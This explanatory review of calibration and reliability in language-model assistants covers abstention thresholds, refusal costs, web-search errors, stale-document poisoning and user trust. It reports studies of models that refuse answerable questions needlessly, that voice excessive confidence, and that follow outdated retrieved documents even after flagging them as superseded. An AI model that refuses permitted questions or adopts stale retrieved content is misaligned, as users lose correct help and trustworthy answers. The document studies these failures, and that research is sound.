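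How well calibrated the model appears also depends on the mix of questions. If nine out of ten questions are about changing facts and the other is about a lasting rule, the same model is right only 68% of the time.

### Calibration within groups

*Multicalibration* requires confidence to match accuracy within each of several chosen groups of questions, not just overall. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018, and Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues applied it to language models in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024). They point out that a model could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated across the two combined.

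They measure the calibration error within a group g as:

error(g) = Σ P(v | g) × (v − accuracy(v, g))²

The sum runs over every confidence level v that the model uses. P(v | g) is the share of the group's answers with that confidence, and accuracy(v, g) is the share of those answers that are right. The model in the example uses only one level, 0.8. Its error is zero overall, but 0.15², or 0.0225, on the rules alone and on the particulars alone.

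Changing the confidence to 95% for rules and 65% for particulars removes both errors. It also lowers the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), from 0.16 to 0.1375. Lower scores are better, and the drop of 0.0225 equals the calibration error that the change removed.

Groups can overlap, so correcting one may disturb another. For example, a question about a new drug guideline belongs to both medicine and recent events. The standard algorithm finds the combination of group and confidence level that contributes most to the error and shifts those scores to match the actual accuracy. It repeats this until every group's error is small. The algorithm changes only the confidence scores, not the model. It requires a set of answers already marked right or wrong and a way to assign each new question to its groups.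 Detommaso and colleagues assigned questions to groups by clustering similar ones or by asking a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a question needs high-school knowledge.

The tests covered four models with up to 13 billion parameters. For law questions, an improved version of the algorithm cut the average calibration error from 0.126 to 0.009, which means the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from roughly 36 percentage points to 9. For medicine, the error fell from 0.062 to 0.006. However, a simple correction that ignored the groups reached 0.010 for law and 0.007 for medicine. The group method beat it on all 16 topics, but usually by little. These results clearly show that the models needed correcting, but they are weaker evidence for correcting each topic separately.

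Topic may be the wrong way to group questions for this purpose, since medicine includes both anatomy, which hardly changes, and guidelines, which do change. The same algorithm would work with groups such as "changing" and "obscure", and Pletenev and colleagues' classifier could already assign questions to the "changing" group.

### Three claims compared

How much should confidence differ between kinds of claims? For an answer from memory, a rough estimate is:

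chance of being right = chance that the model knew the answer at its cutoff × chance that the answer hasn't changed since

The table applies this to three claims, 18 months after a model's cutoff. The chances of having known the answer are illustrative, not measured.

| Claim | Known at the cutoff | Unchanged since | Right today |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook rule | 0.97 | 1 | 0.97 |
| The coach of a club that changes coach every two years on average | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
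| An obscure person's birthday | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |

The 0.47 comes from the hazard-rate formula, assuming an average of 0.5 changes per year over 1.5 years. The birthday can't change, but the model's answer about it is still the least reliable of the three because the model probably never learned the date.

The calculation treats the two chances as independent and assumes that coaches leave at random and at a constant rate, although clubs often replace them after a run of defeats. It also assumes that the model's knowledge of the club extends to the cutoff, and it ignores lucky guesses, including a correct guess at the new coach. The 0.97 is only the chance of stating the rule correctly. If the model then applies the rule correctly 90% of the time, the chance of a right result falls to 0.87.

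The ranking of the claims by reliability also changes with time. The coach's name has a 95% chance of being right at the cutoff, 74% after six months and 45% after 18 months. After about 28 months it is less likely to be right than the birthday. A fixed confidence for "names of coaches" therefore can't stay calibrated. If a developer based it on questions asked three months after the cutoff, when about 84% of the answers would be right, it would be 39 points too high by month 18.

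### How confident is confident enough?

Whether a model should give an answer depends on what a mistake would cost as well as on how likely the answer is to be right. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is above zero only when:

p > L / (1 + L)

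If the penalty for an error is one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% for a three-point penalty and 90% for a nine-point penalty. With a one-point penalty, the model should answer the question about the rule but not the ones about the coach or the birthday. It should keep answering the question about the rule until the penalty reaches about 32 points.

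The model that states 80% confidence in everything would do badly under this scoring. If a wrong answer loses three points, the model would answer every question and lose an average of 0.4 points on each one about a changing fact. If a wrong answer loses nine points, it would decline every question, including those about lasting rules, which would have earned it an average of 0.5 points each.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which states the scoring rule in the instructions so that a model can guess only when a guess is worthwhile. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes their version as giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above t, which is the same rule with t = L/(1 + L).

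Kalai and colleagues tried this on four frontier models. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, as they should. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than a model that always abstained. How far a model scores above constant abstention is given by:

share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − t)

A negative result means that accuracy was below the threshold, so fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at the 75% threshold, and fewer than 90% were right at the 90% threshold. The models became more cautious as the penalty for mistakes increased, but not cautious enough to meet either threshold.

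A model can fail this test because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it doesn't compare that chance with the threshold. Moon tried to separate these two causes in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, the instructions included the probability that the model's answer was right, from 20% to 95%, so the model didn't need to estimate it. Its choice between answering and abstaining still hardly depended on the threshold.

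The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Telling the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at the 75% threshold. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A model that often abstains may therefore be responding to the option to abstain rather than to how much an error matters.

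Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a similar problem in ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. Varying the penalty from 0.1 to 100 points hardly changed how often the models abstained. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding also made little difference.

Wang and colleagues then applied the L/(1 + L) rule themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved all ten models' scores at penalties of ten points or more. But all ten still scored below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. The rule didn't help enough because the models' stated confidence was far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 89%, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 points.

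A small model can be trained to follow the threshold, but the behavior is fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. Training on four thresholds corrected this reversal. After either kind of training, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" made the model answer more than 90% of questions at the 75% threshold, up from very few.

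### The cost of caution

The L/(1 + L) rule treats an abstention as free. But if a model knows the mortgage formula and declines to give it, the user has to look elsewhere. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, therefore charge C points for declining a question that has an answer. The model should then answer when:

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

If an error loses nine points, a two-point penalty for needless refusal lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 90% to 70%. If an error loses three points, the same penalty lowers the threshold from 75% to 25%.

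Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions. Half of the questions had answers, and the other half called for a refusal or a request for clarification, for example because information was missing. To estimate how serious a mistake on each question would be, language models repeatedly compared four questions at a time. The table shows two of the 20 models. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published rates.

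| Result | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions: right | 62% | 75% |
| Answerable questions: wrong | 16% | 22% |
| Answerable questions: declined | 23% | 3% |
| Other questions: correctly declined | 92% | 62% |

Gemini had the better overall score, 0.82 against 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. But half of the test questions called for a refusal, and that share is probably much lower in ordinary use. If we count only the answerable questions, use the study's main penalty of two points for a needless refusal, and penalize all errors equally, GPT-5.6 Sol does better unless the penalty per error is about eight points or more. So Gemini's caution would suit questions about drug doses, where errors are more serious, better than trivia.

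A hedge, such as "I think" or "this may be out of date", inconveniences the user less than a refusal. But if the model hedges every answer, the user can't tell from the hedges which answers are less reliable, whatever their effect on readers. A routine warning about the training cutoff has this problem if the model attaches it to the formula for mortgage payments as readily as to the current mortgage rate.

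### Judging by category or claim by claim

A developer could set a model's confidence by the category of a claim, by signals about the individual claim, or by both. Categories work best for facts like the name of a club's coach. After the coach changes, the model may assign the old name as much confidence as before, but the developer can use public records to find out how often clubs change coaches.

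The main objection to setting confidence by category is that it ignores differences between claims in the same category. Suppose a model knows 30 of 100 obscure birthdays. If the category sets its confidence, the model has 30% confidence in every answer. With a one-point penalty for errors, it would decline all 100 questions, including the 30 it could have answered correctly.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found an example of such hidden differences. After correcting Qwen3-8B's confidence scores by topic, they looked at computer-security questions with scores between 70% and 80%. Average confidence was 76%, close to the accuracy of 75%. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50% of its final answers were right, compared with 91% of the rest. The example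 covers only about 87 answers.

Signals about the individual claim work best for the birthdays. Kadavath and colleagues, and later Ferrando and colleagues, found that models have some ability to distinguish what they have learned from what they haven't. With a perfect signal, a model would give the 30 birthdays it had learned and decline to answer for the other 70.

The main objection is that a signal of this kind often shows whether the model learned an answer, not whether the answer is still true. The signal can also be low because a question has more than one right answer. If someone asks several times for a country that borders France, a model might reply Spain, then Germany, then Italy. All three are right, but a method that measures agreement between answers would give low confidence. Wang and Ni (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct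 Answers*, tested 15 confidence methods on 12,000 factual questions. Accuracy rose with the number of right answers, while estimated confidence fell. The problem was worse in larger models, which have learned more of the possible answers.

The same confidence estimate can also correspond to different levels of accuracy on different kinds of question. Moon asked models how likely their own answers were to be right, then corrected these estimates using TriviaQA, a general trivia dataset. When Moon applied the same correction to PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues built from subjects of varying fame, and let the models answer only when the corrected estimate was above 75%, they scored worse than if they had always abstained. A correction learned on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious instead.

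Some direct evidence supports combining categories with individual signals. Fedorova and colleagues had another language model check Qwen3-8B's reasoning for signs such as expressed uncertainty, a revised claim or an independent check of a step. They then corrected the confidence scores using topics, these signs, or both. The table shows the Brier scores for each method, where lower is better.

| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
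|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Signs in the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Combining topics with signs in the reasoning gave the best score on all four sets, but on three of them the signs accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Topics helped more on PopQA, possibly because it has so many obscure subjects, though a topic is only an indirect guide to how obscure a fact is.

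The main objection to combining them is that it takes a lot of data. Somebody has to mark a large set of answers that resemble users' real questions, and each additional group leaves fewer examples per group. Detommaso and colleagues found that the original multicalibration algorithm overfitted noise in its data. Before they modified it, its Brier score on MMLU was 0.252, worse than the 0.230 from an ordinary correction without groups. For changing facts, the marked answers also go out of date.

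The three-claim calculation suggests combining two estimates in a way that needs less data. Signals from the model could be used to estimate the chance that it knew the answer at its cutoff, and public records to estimate the chance that the answer still holds. Pletenev and colleagues' inconclusive results are little evidence for or against this version, because their label didn't account for how often an answer changes or how old the model is.

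### Saying less instead of nothing

When confidence in an answer is too low, a model can often change the claim instead of withholding it. For a particular fact that changes often, the simplest change is to add a date. "As of January 2026, the club's coach was X" remains true after X leaves. In the three-claim example, dating the claim raises its chance of being right from 45% to 95%. The user still has to find out whether X has left, but now knows what to check. The date has to be right, however, and models often misstate their cutoffs. Llama-2 also gave many names that were already out of date before its cutoff, and those claims would be false if dated to the cutoff.

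A model can also give a less specific answer. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, give the example of a model that is unsure which US city is the largest. It could say "possibly Los Angeles", but it could also say "a coastal city", which is vaguer and more likely to be true. (The largest by population is New York.)

The researchers ask the model the same question many times and group the answers that mean the same thing. They start with the most common answer and add others in order of similarity. If the most common answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016. At each stage, a language model writes a sentence that fits all the answers added so far and none of the others. The researchers then use questions with known answers to find how vague the sentences must be to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. With this method, a model with 7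 billion parameters made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a difficult question set by giving less specific answers.

The limit on errors holds for questions like those used to set it, but it may not hold for other kinds. Outdated names are a likely source of errors. If every attempt names the former coach, there are no other answers to add, so the sentence stays specific even though it is wrong.

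Obscure birthdays are also difficult. DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. A vaguer answer that covers all three, "in the first seven months of the year", is still false, because he was born in autumn. An answer vague enough to be safe might be no more useful than "I don't know", which Jiang and colleagues describe as equivalent to listing every possible answer.

In a long reply, a model can mark just the doubtful part. Suppose a reply contains nine claims that each have a 97% chance of being right and one with a 45% chance. If the chances are independent, the whole reply has a 34% chance of containing no errors. Marking the weak claim would show the user what to check without casting doubt on the other nine, as a warning about the whole reply would. Detommaso and colleagues suggest colouring answers from red to green according to their confidence scores.

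Software could also delete the doubtful claims. Jiang and colleagues attribute this approach to Mohri and Hashimoto, and note that it doesn't suit answers that consist of a single fact. Whether it works also depends on which claim is doubtful, since the instructions for `dotenv` remain useful without a version number but not without the package's name.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. An earlier version listed "Express uncertainty" among its guidelines, which are defaults that users and developers can change, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of these is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about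 what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

Anthropic's constitution, in the version published in January 2026, asks its Claude models to be calibrated and open about how confident they are.

The models don't yet meet these aims consistently. When Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra failed to answer an AA-Omniscience question correctly, they gave a wrong answer more than half the time, even though the instructions favoured admitting ignorance. Asking a model to be calibrated also doesn't specify which groups of claims its confidence should match. A model that states 80% confidence in everything would be calibrated on average if it were right 80% of the time overall.

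Examples could make such guidance more precise, for instance by showing a model how to treat a formula and a current interest rate in the same reply. But in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many of the Spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

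## Does searching the web remove the problem?

An assistant can look up an answer instead of lowering its confidence in a remembered one. Searching helps a great deal with recent events, as GPT-5.2's results on Zhang and colleagues' news questions showed, but the model still missed about a quarter of those questions with search. A search can also introduce new errors.

### From question to answer

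A language model needs a search tool to read web pages. Its developer connects the tool and describes it in the model's instructions. The model writes a query, and the surrounding software runs it and adds text from the pages to the model's input. Engineers call this *retrieval-augmented generation*. The model may still have learned an old answer that conflicts with the new page.

The process has five steps, and a model can get a changing fact wrong at any of them. Suppose a user asks for the average 30-year mortgage rate in December 2026, when it is 7.21%, but the model was trained on the December 2025 rate of 6.19%.

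| Step | A possible error |
|---|---|
| Decide whether to search | The model answers "6.19%" from memory |
| Write a query | The model takes its cutoff for the present and adds "2025" to the query |
| Choose pages | The model relies on a report from last December |
| Reconcile the page with memory | The model finds 7.21% but prefers the figure it remembers |
| Write the answer | The model copies the 15-year rate from the same page |

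Skipping the search or reading an old page is much less likely to cause an error in the formula for the monthly payment. A model can probably give the formula without searching, and a page from 2010 has the same formula as one from last week.

### What developers tell models about searching

Developers influence the first step through the system prompt. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) writes that Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the system prompts for its chat products. The published prompts leave out the tool descriptions, which may contain more rules about searching.

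The system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, published in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), the Korean edition of the company's documentation, gives the model's cutoff as the end of June 2026. If a user asks about current news, such as who holds an office, the prompt instructs Claude to give its latest information, note that this may be outdated and point to web search. The same applies wherever its knowledge "could be superseded". A separate instruction is to flag any specific names, figures or web addresses that Claude can't verify, whether or not they are likely to change.

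Anthropic therefore separates lasting from changing information and treats unverifiable particulars as a different problem. But these instructions mostly concern what Claude tells the user when it hasn't searched. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial comparison of prompts, dates a stricter rule to April 17, 2026. That rule requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world. The examples include who holds a role, what something costs and whether a law still applies, so the requirement covers changing rules as well as changing particulars. The rule includes the line "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search."

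That last instruction makes sense because models often give outdated answers confidently. But the section is missing from the April 16 prompt in Anthropic's own archive, *System Prompts* (2026), so its wording and status are less certain. The official version does include an instruction for Claude to search again if the first results aren't relevant.

A model also has to recognise when a question is about the present. This is obvious when the question is about the price of a phone. The earlier question about lead in factory workers' blood seems to be about lasting medical knowledge, but the answer depends on current regulations.

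Anthropic sometimes writes a recent fact into the prompt by hand. Willison notes that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included the fact that Donald Trump was president, to prevent answers that denied it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, which had a later cutoff. The prompt for Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes in another post, includes a description of a temporary suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 and an instruction to check for newer information when Claude can search. This approach suits a few prominent facts, but nobody could keep such a list up to date for the coach of every football team.

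Anthropic's help page advises people to use search when up-to-date information is essential, and to ask for it explicitly if they want to be sure Claude searches. Other companies' products seem to use search similarly. GPT-4o, for example, searched mainly for answers that were likely to change.

### When an outdated page replaces a right answer

A search can make an answer worse if it returns an old page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured how often this happens when the model already knows the current answer.

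The researchers collected 317 cases in which official guidance had reversed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one well-known legal case, the US Supreme Court in 2024 ended a 40-year-old doctrine that judges should defer to federal agencies. For each case, the researchers wrote a question and two documents in the same format, one supporting the current answer and the other the old one. Both drew on official sources that carried dates, so the outdated document was genuine and had once been right.

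They first asked each question without a document, then asked it again with the outdated one. Their measure counts only the questions that a model could answer without help:

poisoning rate = answers right alone but wrong with the outdated document / answers right alone

Without an instruction to trust the document, the rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. The rates rose to 66% and 75% with an instruction to follow the dated documentation if it conflicted with the models' prior knowledge. Labelling the document "most current" made no detectable difference once the models had this instruction.

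The lower figures are more relevant to ordinary search, because the higher ones come from tests in which the models were told to give up the right answer. The lower figures rest on only 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen, so each has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Still, it is a serious problem if a single old page makes a model give up roughly a third of its right answers.

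In tests with the instruction, poisoning rates for four open models varied by model and subject. They were highest in medicine, at 91% for Llama 3.1 70B and 85% for Qwen2.5 72B, and lowest in software, at 17–35%. Larger models were not consistently safer. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 failed to correctly answer 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly without a document.

The same four models followed the up-to-date document in 97–100% of trials. They could read and use a page, but they relied too readily on whichever page they received. Models sometimes identified a document as superseded or uncertain and then followed it anyway.

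The rates don't measure how often search makes answers worse in practice. Ahmed and colleagues put a single outdated document in the input, whereas a search usually returns several pages, some of which may be current. Most of the 317 cases concern changing rules, such as treatments and laws, so the rates may differ for names and prices. Another language model marked the answers and agreed with the final human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200, so marking errors are too rare to explain the main result.

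### Relevant pages can be out of date

A search engine that ranks pages only by relevance can't reliably distinguish this week's mortgage report from last year's, because both have nearly the same words in the title and text. If the old report scores 0.92 for relevance and the new one 0.90, the old report comes first. Suppose the engine also scores recency, giving the old report 0.2 and the new one 1. Averaging the two scores puts the new report first, with 0.95 against 0.56.

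Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking method of this kind on sets of one current and two outdated documents. The method combined relevance with recency and signs that one document had replaced another. With accurate dates, it cut the poisoning rate in medicine and law by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and a small Qwen model. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

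However, a page's date is only a rough guide to whether the page is still correct. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force, and a page published yesterday may repeat a figure from last year. A preference for new pages could also rank a poor recent explanation of the mortgage formula above a good old one. Checking a changing fact requires knowing the period in which the claim was true, and a publication date gives at best the start of that period.

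In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources stated when the old advice stopped applying. They gave each model the same old document and the same question twice, once with a date when the advice was valid and once with a date after it had ended. A model that used the dates well would switch from the old answer to the new one. With dates alone, the four models changed their answers only slightly.

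The researchers then added an explicit statement of when the old advice stopped applying. Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller versions improved less.

The weak response to dates alone is only partly a failure of the models, because a document's age doesn't show whether it has been replaced. The large models clearly could apply an end date when they had one. Copying the internal signals at the question's date from one prompt to the other changed the odds of the old answer over the new one in Llama 3.1 70B by a factor of about 2,500. That test used at most 20 cases per model, all chosen because the model already gave different answers at the two dates.

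Few web pages include an end date for their information. A club's announcement of a new coach stays online after the coach leaves, usually with no note that it is out of date. The assistant needs a second page to find out whether the coach has left.

### How assistants answer questions about the news

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised the largest audit of deployed assistants, with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. For the resulting report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025), journalists rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to 30 questions audiences had asked about the news.

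EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. That isn't the share of answers that were false, because it also counts sourcing problems, such as missing links and links to pages that don't support the claim. Sourcing was the most common issue, at 31% of answers. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of all answers, and the rate was similar for all four assistants (18–22%).

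The audit has real examples of errors at most of the steps in the mortgage table. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May three of the assistants named him as the current pope. Gemini cited no page and suggested that the user consult the broadcaster's website, so it had probably not searched. Copilot said Francis was still pope but gave the date of his death in the same answer, so it had the right information and failed to reconcile the two.

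Copilot also chose a poor page when someone asked about bird flu. It cited a 2006 BBC article to report that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini cited a current White House page about US tariffs on Canada and Mexico but misreported it. It described them as tariffs on goods including "fentanyl-related items", but the page presented the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking.

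The share of answers with significant issues also varied by question. These figures leave out sourcing.

| Question | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Is Trump starting a trade war? | 48% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

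This seems to support the idea that changing facts are harder even with search, although the questions also differ in other ways. The one about Orbán requires carefully separating fact from opinion, while the one about the World Cup needs only a number. The earthquake question shows that a fact can remain hard to look up after it stops changing. The story was no longer developing when the broadcasters asked about it, but reports with earlier death tolls were still online, and assistants often combine articles from different dates.

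Two features of the audit may have made the assistants look worse. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could have steered them towards old or unsuitable pages. Some raters were also judging how the assistants had treated journalism from the raters' own employer.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the BBC's own two sets of answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, but with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop could be chance. Assistants also refused fewer questions, 0.5% in the full audit compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. The report cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots' non-response rate dropped from 31% to zero in the year to August 2025 as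 they adopted web search. Search can thus lead an assistant to answer from a bad page when it would otherwise have said "I don't know."

More recent tests have found better results, though none repeats the EBU's method. In a preprint summarised by the Social Science Research Council, six commercial chatbots were tested on 2,100 questions about that day's news. Many scored above 90% on multiple-choice questions. No model could have learned the day's events in training, so search evidently works well for many current facts. Accuracy was lower in Hindi, and it fell sharply when a question contained a slightly wrong premise.

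False premises don't always mislead chatbots. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes an August 2026 test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. Journalists often rebut prominent propaganda, and an assistant can find those rebuttals. Journalists are less likely to have corrected a small mistake in one user's question, which may explain the difference between the two tests.

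*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is the closest study to a follow-up on changing rules. Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026 and scored the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several chatbots also gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A chatbot can find a current page and read it correctly, yet still give a rule that doesn't apply to the user.

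### What search changes

With search, a correct answer depends less on what the model remembers and more on whether it finds a current page and reads it correctly. A simple estimate is:

chance of being right = s × c × r + (1 − s) × m

Here s is the chance that the model searches, c the chance that the page it relies on is still right, r the chance that it reads the page correctly, and m the chance that its remembered answer is right. The estimate assumes that the model always follows the page, as the models in Ahmed and colleagues' study often did.

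In the earlier example, the model has a 45% chance of naming the football coach correctly 18 months after its cutoff. If c is 90% and r is 95%, both illustrative figures, always searching raises that chance to 86%. Searching helps even more with an obscure birthday, where the page's age doesn't matter. If the model finds a page with the date 80% of the time, its chance of being right rises from 30% to at least 76%. For a textbook rule that the model already gets right 97% of the time, a search with the same risk of misreading would lower the figure to 95%.

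The decision to search matters most for the coach. If the model searches only 30% of the time, its chance of being right is 57%, even though the page is as good as before and the model reads it as well. A model that searches only when it is uncertain may skip these cases, since it can be confident of a former coach's name. Requiring a search for every question about the present avoids this problem but leads to many unnecessary searches. A developer who needs to limit searches could prioritize facts that have changed often in the past.

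## How can users be helped to tell which answers to trust?

Users have to decide whether to believe an assistant's answer, whether it comes from memory or from a web page. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 122 people answers and explanations from three models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. The models' own confidence, which participants didn't see, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

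On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, got only about half of these questions right, because the researchers had chosen many on which the models had low confidence. People who ask newer chatbots easier questions may overestimate them less.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was correct. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the answer came with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

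People also judge a model by its earlier answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. When they did, a program could partly predict their changes from the text of the two questions.

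These expectations can mislead people because models' abilities are uneven. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. Someone who sees the first model fail at calculus will ask it only arithmetic questions and get only correct answers. Someone who sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus may ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, and a third of its answers will be wrong. The second person gets more wrong answers, although the second model can answer everything the first one can. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable real models such as GPT-4 can likewise do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to ask them.

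### Does a sound explanation lend credit to a wrong figure?

A chatbot's reply often combines a general rule with a specific fact. A user who finds that the explanation of a mortgage payment makes sense may also believe the interest rate in the next sentence, which could be a year old. The same could happen with a citation or a drug dose.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a sound explanation leads people to trust an unrelated mistake next to it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues came closest in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers. When the AI was wrong, 78% of people's final answers agreed with it if it gave no explanation and 83% if it gave one. When the AI was right, an explanation raised agreement from 67% to 78%. But the researchers had produced the explanations for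 wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, so those explanations argued for the error itself.

Users could sometimes have spotted a wrong answer from the figures in its explanation. One reply claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions.

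*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which included a wrong figure in otherwise sensible text. Each of 5,151 people saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The right medical answer gave a typical starting dose of 100 mg twice daily for labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong one gave 500 mg and higher later doses, but was otherwise identical. Across the three topics, people rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. They were warier of medical answers in general, but showed no sign of being better at spotting the wrong ones.

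This shows that people often miss a wrong figure in a fluent answer. To test whether the surrounding explanation causes this, a trial would need to present the same wrong dose with a sound explanation, with a poor one, and with no explanation. It could use the method from *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), which planted plausible errors in a chatbot's replies and measured how far they carried over into people's finished work.

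### Aids that researchers have tried on users

An aid can fail to stop people from following wrong answers (over-reliance), or it can discourage them from following right ones (under-reliance). Four trials measured both.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested hedges on medical questions with 404 people. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying a model's uncertainty on medical questions with 192 people. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested a written warning and highlighted words with 397 people, using logic questions from a law school admission test. Kim and colleagues tested explanations and links to sources in the same experiment.

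Each pair of figures in the table shows how often people followed the AI, first without the aid and then with it. A good aid makes people follow wrong answers less often and right answers more often.

| Aid | Questions | People compared | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Followed the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but…" | Medical | 196 | 67% → 52% | 89% → 90% |
| One percentage for the whole answer | Medical | 96 | 52% → 55% | 83% → 77% |
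| A percentage for each reasoning step | Medical | 96 | 52% → 52% | 83% → 82% |
| Highlighted words | Medical | 96 | 52% → 57% | 83% → 89% |
| Highlighted words | Logic | 197 | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% |
| A warning to verify | Logic | 199 | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% |
| Links to sources | Factual | 308 | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% |

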